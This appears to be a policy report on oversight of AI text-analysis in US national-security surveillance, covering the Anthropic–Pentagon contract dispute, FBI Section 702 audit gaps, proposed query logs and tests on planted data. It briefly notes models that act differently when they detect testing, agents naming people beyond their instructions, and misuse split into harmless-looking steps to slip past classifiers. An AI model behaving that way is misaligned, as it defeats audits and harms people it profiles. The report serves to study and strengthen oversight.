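The first rule requires national security agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system their personnel depend on. They must also make sure that no company can make material changes to the system without the government's knowledge and approval. A remote off switch would clearly break this rule, and so would an unannounced update that made a model more reluctant to read Americans' messages.

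The clause's effect on a written ban on surveillance is less clear. A written ban alone gives the vendor no technical power over the system, as Judge Lin found in Anthropic's case. But a vendor that can end the contract when the customer breaks the rules does have a way to prevent use. A cautious agency will refuse both the ban and the right to terminate. It is also unclear whether the clause covers refusals that the vendor trained into the model before delivery, because the vendor isn't intervening but the model may still decline an order.

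The second clause requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, including contracts on which the company is only a subcontractor. Agencies can do so "for default", meaning the supplier has failed to perform, or "for convenience", which requires no fault. An agency head may grant a waiver for up to a year if national security requires it, and must report the waiver to two of the president's senior advisers within 30 days.

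In principle, this second clause could also protect people. The policies it refers to include the memorandum's ban on unauthorised or unlawful surveillance, so an agency should also drop a company that repeatedly helps with illegal spying. But the agency that ordered the spying would have to make that decision, and it can much more easily identify a company that refuses.

### Who should decide what is lawful

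The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law or cut a budget, but nobody outside Anthropic can vote out its chief executive. If one supplier can forbid domestic surveillance, another can forbid using its model to help enforce immigration law or defend Taiwan. Many people who admire the first refusal would be appalled by the second. Amodei accepted part of this argument, saying that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

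The military also needs to know in advance what its tools will do. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the appeals court took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. The argument is strongest for weapons, but it also applies to reading text. If an agency intercepted a million messages during an attack, some of them from Americans, an analyst would have no time to ask a company's lawyers whether searching all the messages counts as mass surveillance.

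Anthropic's argument starts from a gap in the law. An agency that promises to use a model only for lawful purposes can still use it to analyse data it has bought about Americans, which is much of what Anthropic wanted to prevent. Amodei told the department that AI had changed what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". A company that believes this can reasonably refuse to sell its model for such analysis, even if the analysis is legal.

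The company also gave a technical reason, warning that using Claude for domestic surveillance could mean "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". The experiments in which AI agents named people they hadn't been asked to identify suggest that this risk is real. A supplier usually knows more than its customer about how its product fails, so the customer has reason to take such warnings seriously.

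The two arguments conflict less than they appear to from the lawsuit. The government can be right that a company shouldn't control how the military uses its tools, and Anthropic can be right to walk away from the sale. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which would have respected both positions. The democratic argument justifies the Pentagon in choosing a different model, but it gives much less support to an order that stops a contractor from using Claude for unrelated business.

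### Private terms as a substitute for law

For eight months, from the July contract to the March designation, a clause in Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using one of the most capable models for mass surveillance of Americans. The clause had advantages over a statute. Anthropic could write it without waiting for Congress and target a use that existing law had missed. The public also learned more about the military's plans for AI from the dispute over the clause than from any official disclosure.

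The protection lasted only as long as the customer accepted it. The Pentagon announced eight other suppliers about two months after the designation. A supplier has little bargaining power over a customer that can replace it so quickly, and other suppliers have seen from the dispute what they may lose by refusing. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A smaller company might have failed before a ruling.

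The wording of OpenAI's reported ban may be as strong as Anthropic's. The ban's value depends on whether it adopts the Pentagon's narrow definition of mass domestic surveillance and whether OpenAI can see what happens on a classified network.

The people these clauses protect are not parties to them. If an agency used Claude to find the woman in Ohio who was organising a march, the breach would be a matter between the agency and Anthropic. She would probably never hear of it, and she would have little chance of suing over a contract she had not signed. Foreign students would have even less protection, because Anthropic's ban covered only surveillance of Americans and its terms expressly allowed analysis of foreign intelligence.

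Usage policies are more useful against ordinary customers, who cannot threaten their supplier. A recruitment agency that loses its account for profiling applicants may have to find another provider, explain itself or stop. Even against these customers, a policy is weakest when they could use an open-weight model instead, as OpenAI found when it banned the operators of the monitoring tool.

Congress could enact the limit that Anthropic tried to impose. A statute that defined mass surveillance to include the analysis of purchased data would change what "any lawful use" means in all of the Pentagon's AI contracts. The department could keep that clause, and no supplier would have to risk its business by asking for an exception.

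## Checking how text-analysis tools are used

A law against analysing purchased data would restrain an agency only if someone could find out what its analysts had asked a model to do. To check each use, an overseer needs to know which data the model could access, what instruction it received, which records it read, what it produced and how someone used the output. Search logs usually record only the search term, which is just part of the instruction, and the FBI's logs omitted some search terms.

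### The filter that nobody counted

Under a 2024 law, an FBI supervisor or lawyer must approve in advance each search for an American in messages collected under Section 702, and the Justice Department must audit the search within 180 days, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. Justice Department auditors see the written justification, the search term, the date and the analyst's name, according to the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog. A separate team of seven FBI auditors also checks every such search. There were 7,413 searches in 2025, or about 20 a week for each FBI auditor, which is few enough to read carefully.

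Between April and November 2024, 98.5 per cent of the FBI's searches for Americans complied with the rules. But since 2014 one of the FBI's main systems had included a "participants filter". After running a search, an analyst could open a list of people who had been in contact with surveillance targets, choose one and read that person's messages. The software did not require a justification or approval, and it did not record each use. Justice Department staff noticed the filter while reviewing a field office in August 2024. In February 2025 they decided that each use was a separate search, and the FBI switched the filter off until it could record each use.

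Nobody can now count the earlier uses. Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) objects that the FBI's search total and compliance rate for 2024 both rest on incomplete data. The board's staff think the risk to privacy was probably minimal, because the filter almost always returned messages that the original search had already found. That is a reasonable argument about how many messages analysts could see, but it has little bearing on whom they singled out, and picking one American out of a foreign target's correspondence is different from reading it.

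On March 17, 2026, the surveillance court renewed the programme but raised concerns about filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies, according to Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). CyberScoop reports that the court wants agencies to count it as a search when they use a filter to look for information on Americans, and that the administration planned to appeal.

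The opinion is still secret. The American Prospect (2026) describes a 180-day rule for publishing such opinions, and that period ended in mid-September, 180 days after the ruling. EPIC, a privacy group, sued for the opinion on November 24. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, told the Daily Herald that the court's concern was a "sign that the oversight system is working". The system did eventually work, but overseers took ten years to notice the menu.

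A language model can do the filter's job without the user choosing a person from a menu. The Justice Department counted the filter as a search because the filter used the chosen person's account as a search term. That reasoning might not cover a model that reads the results of a search by topic and then names an American.

### A log entry for one question

Suppose an analyst asks a model who is organising the march in Ohio. The table shows an invented log entry that would let an overseer reconstruct what happened.

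| Field | Sample entry | Would a log of search terms show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Person and time | Analyst 4471, Wednesday, 10:32 | Yes |
| Reason | Possible foreign influence on demonstrations | Only if the system treats the question as a search for an American |
| Data within reach | 2.1 million messages, from all cases | No |
| Model | Version, settings and standing instructions | No |
| Question | "Who is organising Saturday's march?" | Perhaps, but it contains no name |
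| Model's own searches | "sound van", "fountain noon", then her email address | Only if the software records the model's searches as well as the analyst's |
| Records read | 412 messages, listed by number, 37 of them from Americans | No |
| Answer | Names her as the likely organiser and cites three messages | No |
| Earlier attempts | Two: one named someone else, one named nobody | No |
| Analyst's checks | Opened one of the three cited messages | No |
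| Action | Sent her name to an FBI field office | No |

The full entry shows that the model read Americans' messages, that a woman's name appeared only on the third attempt, and that the analyst passed the name on after checking a third of the evidence. A reviewer who saw only the search terms might conclude that the analyst had asked a general question about a march.

The log has to include the answer because the question may not indicate what the answer will contain. For example, "Summarise this week's bookings of vans and sound equipment" could produce the same name.

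The "data within reach" field is useful before an analyst asks the model any questions. If the agency connects the model only to the messages in one case, the analyst can't use it to search messages outside that case. An overseer can check that limit once instead of reading thousands of questions.

European law already requires parts of such a log. Under a 2016 directive, police systems must record when and why someone consults or discloses personal data and, as far as possible, who did it. The directive doesn't mention the question put to a model or the answer. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but it specifies the contents in detail only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must include the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. When the rules apply in December 2027, systems that recognise faces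 will have to record all of these details, but systems that recognise a writer's style will not.

A full log is also dangerous to keep, because it lists in one place the people whom models have profiled and the reasons. In 2024 Chinese hackers who had broken into US phone companies reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps, and a log like this would be at least as attractive a target as those systems. The log needs its own access limits and a deletion date.

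### Tracing an answer to its sources

US intelligence agencies have standards for showing where a claim came from. Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203 requires analysts to describe how credible their sources are and to separate what they know from what they infer. ICD 206 requires finished reports to give enough detail for a reader to find the sources. In Just Security, Patel doubts that language models can meet either standard, because they generate text from patterns across their training data and a given statement may not come from any particular document.

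This objection is strong when a model answers from memory but weaker when it searches an archive. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds the relevant messages and gives them to the model along with the question. The model cites the messages by number, so a reader can open them. Patel accepts that this method might help but calls it unproven for intelligence work, and the government has not disclosed whether it uses it.

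Studies published in 2025 found that citations often failed in other fields:

- Researchers at Stanford tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that retrieve real cases. The tools gave false or wrongly sourced answers between 17 and 33 per cent of the time.
- A study in *Nature Communications* checked medical answers from GPT-4o with web search. About 30 per cent of individual statements had no support in the sources the model cited.
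- Journalists working with the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union assessed about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. They found serious sourcing problems in 31 per cent.

The models in these studies are much weaker than today's, so current error rates are probably lower. There are no public figures for intelligence archives, where the messages are short, informal and full of allusions.

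Better citation would still leave two problems. First, a real message may not support the conclusion drawn from it. "Sound van is booked" shows that the woman booked a van, not that she leads the march. ICD 203 addresses this by requiring the analyst to label the claim that she leads the march as a judgment. Second, a citation doesn't show what the model left out, such as a message in which someone else says he is in charge. A reviewer needs the list of all 412 records to find such a message.

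### Answers that change and predictions that nobody can check

An auditor who repeats an analyst's question to a language model may get a different answer. In September 2025, researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave an open-weight model the same prompt 1,000 times, using the setting that is supposed to remove randomness, and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because of how servers group requests for processing. After the researchers rewrote the software so that grouping no longer affected the answers, all 1,000 matched, but the model ran more slowly. An agency with its own servers could make the same change and accept the slower speed so that auditors could reproduce any answer exactly.

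The log has to include the attempts the analyst discarded. Otherwise, an analyst can keep asking until the model gives the answer they want. If the model names the woman in three runs out of ten, someone who asks five times has an 83 per cent chance of seeing her name at least once.

A reproducible answer can still be wrong, and for some questions nobody can check whether it is. Patel, writing in Just Security, gives recognising a military facility during an exercise as an example of a task with a checkable answer. But if a model predicts that someone will attack and no attack happens, the prediction may have been wrong or something may have prevented the attack.

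Acting on the predictions makes them harder to assess. Suppose a model flags 200 people, agents visit all of them, and none commits an attack. The result would be the same whether every visit prevented an attack or all 200 people were harmless. A proper experiment would leave a randomly chosen half of them alone. An agency is unlikely to accept that for suspected attackers, but it might for people predicted to do something less dangerous, such as overstay their visas.

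Overseers can still test the reasons behind a flag. They can check that the cited messages exist and contain the alleged threat. They can also give the model the same messages with the writer's name, nationality or religion changed and see whether the flag disappears. If it does, the agency shouldn't use the model for this purpose, even though nobody knows which of its predictions were right.

### How far reviewers trust the machine

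US agencies often defend these systems by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. The best experiments on this safeguard come from fields other than text analysis, and their results are discouraging.

In a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology*, 27 radiologists assessed breast scans alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only about 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced about 46 per cent.

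Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official quoted earlier, and Lauren Kahn ran an experiment closer to military work. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice from an AI. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to trust it too much, while those who knew the most were more balanced. A short training course could therefore make analysts overconfident in AI.

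A model's reading of text is easier to check than its reading of a scan, because an analyst who opens the woman's message can see at once that it is about a van. But analysts save time only if they don't open every message, and a model can write a confident paragraph based on weak evidence.

An agency can check whether its reviewers are paying attention. It can insert answers it knows are wrong into their work and count how many they reject. It can also compare how often reviewers overrule the model with how often the model is wrong in tests. If 10 per cent of the model's flags are wrong and reviewers reject only one flag in a thousand, they are catching almost none of its errors.

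### What the AI companies can see

Companies that host models have better records of how they are used than most overseers do, and have built tools to search those records. Anthropic described one such tool, Clio, in December 2024. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and the model writes a title for each group. Clio discards groups with too few users. Staff can see patterns in how people use Claude without reading the conversations. In a test on nearly 20,000 invented conversations, Clio recovered the correct topics 94 per cent of the time. It also helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam, whose individual requests looked harmless.

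A tool like Clio could show a regulator that profiling forum users had become a common use of a model, but it could not reveal a single stalker because it is designed to hide small groups. A data broker's requests might also go unnoticed in a large group labelled something like "summarising online discussions".

Misuse classifiers, which score individual requests, cover some of what Clio misses. They can catch a customer who openly asks to unmask a critic, but they can't easily catch one who splits the job into steps that each look harmless, as Li did.

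Neither method covers the most sensitive uses. Some business customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the provider deletes prompts and answers after processing them. A classifier may still score a request during processing, but investigators have no text to read afterward. On classified networks, the scores stay with the government, as they do for Claude Gov. People who run an open-weight model themselves send nothing to its developer.

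Monitoring how people use a service also involves analyzing what they write. Clio uses a model to read private conversations and infer what users are trying to do. When Anthropic uses it to enforce its rules, the results can be traced to individual accounts, though only a few staff are allowed to see them. Courts or governments could demand the same results. A regulator that wants better information from AI companies should therefore ask for counts and test results before asking for conversations.

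### Who could do the checking

Several public bodies could inspect these records, but their powers cover different parts of the problem.

| Body | What it can inspect | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Federal agencies' records on counterterrorism, including classified ones | Publish findings and advice | Cannot give orders; one member out of five |
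| Inspectors general | Their own agency's records | Investigate, demand documents, recommend changes | The president can fire them |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | What the government files about Section 702 | Refuse approval or require changes | Eleven judges who also sit on other courts; no view of purchased data |
| EU data protection authorities | Records of companies and most public bodies | Order changes, ban processing, fine companies | No general power over national security |
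| EU AI Office | Documents and models from developers of general-purpose AI | Test models, seek fines | Little view of what customers ask |

The privacy board is the most obvious candidate in the United States, because its staff can study classified programmes and tell the public about them. But it needs three members for a quorum, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), and President Trump removed its Democratic members in January 2025. Beth Williams is the only member named in the board's *Events and Press*, which lists its work in 2026.

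Two of the fired members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued and won in May 2025. The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling while the government appealed, then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided a similar one (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). The Supreme Court's decision in June 2026 gave presidents unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*. In November the Brennan Center was still asking for an exception, as the title of its *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026) indicates.

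The board's remaining staff can still criticise the government. In one 2026 report, they found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigour. In their Section 702 report, however, they called the programme one of the country's most valuable intelligence tools. No quorum voted on that report, although an earlier board had approved the project in December 2024. A study of language models would need the same access but would not have that earlier approval.

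Inspectors general have more staff and can see how an agency works from the inside. In 2025, the Justice Department's inspector general examined the FBI's searches and concluded that the widespread violations of earlier years appeared to have stopped. But the independence of inspectors general is also in doubt, since President Trump fired about 17 of them in January 2025. A judge later found the firings unlawful but did not reinstate them. The attorney general can block an audit by the department's inspector general to protect intelligence information, though Congress must be notified.

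The surveillance court has the strongest power, because it can refuse to approve the procedures. It must also appoint outside lawyers to examine each yearly application, according to ODNI. But it relies heavily on what the Justice Department tells it, which is how it learned of the participants filter. If the department doesn't regard a question to a model as a search, the court may never hear about it.

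European data protection authorities can enter a company's premises, demand its data and order it to stop. They are the only bodies in the table that could trace how a recruiter's question to a model led to an applicant's rejection, but they have too few people to do this often. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed staff from the authorities in all 27 member states for a 2024 report, and most described a shortage of resources. The AI Office, with more than 125 staff in 2025, has more technical expertise but deals mainly with developers.

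### Tests on planted data

Before using a system, an agency could test it by planting messages from invented people in a copy of the agency's archive. Some would be Americans organising lawful events, and others would be foreigners planning attacks. Testers would ask the model ordinary questions and count how often it named an American without approval, recovered a hidden name or accused the wrong person. Because the testers wrote the messages, they would know the right answers.

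An agency would need roughly 30,000 tests without a failure to show that a model's failure rate is below one in 10,000. If the model made no mistakes in only 300 tests, its true failure rate could still be about 1 per cent. Software can write and run 30,000 tests, but the agency would have to repeat them whenever the model changed. A sensible time to do so would be when the government approves material changes to these systems, as NSPM-11 already requires.

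Models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Planting invented people in the live archive would make this less likely, but an invented plot could start a real investigation. The agency could keep the plots in a copy of the archive and put only harmless invented Americans in the live one. If one of them turned up in an intelligence report, the auditors would know that the safeguards had failed. None of these tests would show whether the model can predict real attacks, because invented messages have no real outcomes to check predictions against.

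### Compulsory logs and public figures

The SAFE Act, a bill that Senator Mike Lee introduced in February 2026, would expand the existing audits. According to Congress.wiki (2026), its main requirements are audits of the FBI's searches every 180 days, inspector general audits every three years and more public reporting. In a letter published by the Consumer Federation of America, civil society groups warned Congress that AI would make privacy violations "harder to detect". More frequent audits will help only if "search" includes a question to a model, because otherwise the log that auditors check will be incomplete.

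A fuller log would need little storage but many people to review it. If 10,000 analysts each asked 20 questions per working day, they would produce about 50 million entries a year. At five kilobytes each, the entries would fit on an ordinary laptop. Reading them all, at five minutes per entry, would take more than 2,000 full-time auditors, compared with the FBI's seven.

Checking a random 1 per cent of entries would require only about 20 auditors and would reveal common abuses. But an analyst who made ten improper requests would have a 90 per cent chance of having none of them checked. The auditors should therefore also read every entry in which the model's output included an American's name and the analyst passed it on. They could use a second model to help sort the rest, but would need to check its output too.

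Another objection to heavy auditing, raised by PCLOB staff, is that agents may avoid necessary searches and could miss a threat. Officials said that paperwork, "audit fatigue" and fear of punishment may have contributed to the fall in the FBI's searches for information about Americans since 2023. Automatic logging would reduce the paperwork, since an analyst would have to write only the reason for a search. But it would not reduce the fear of punishment and might increase it, because the log would record every careless question.

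In May 2025, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence concluded that the FBI lacked the resources to set up near-real-time monitoring of its searches within a year. Adding logs to a new AI system before analysts start using it should be easier than changing a database from 2014.

Secrecy is a good reason to keep individual log entries from the public, but not from a judge or a cleared inspector. It is a weaker reason to withhold totals. The government already publishes how many foreigners it targets and how often the FBI searches for Americans, so it could also publish how many Americans its models identified and how often reviewers rejected the models' answers. Test results need more care, because publishing how often a model misses a planted plot could help someone planning a real one. But publishing how often it identifies a planted protest organiser would mainly help Congress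 decide whether the safeguards work.
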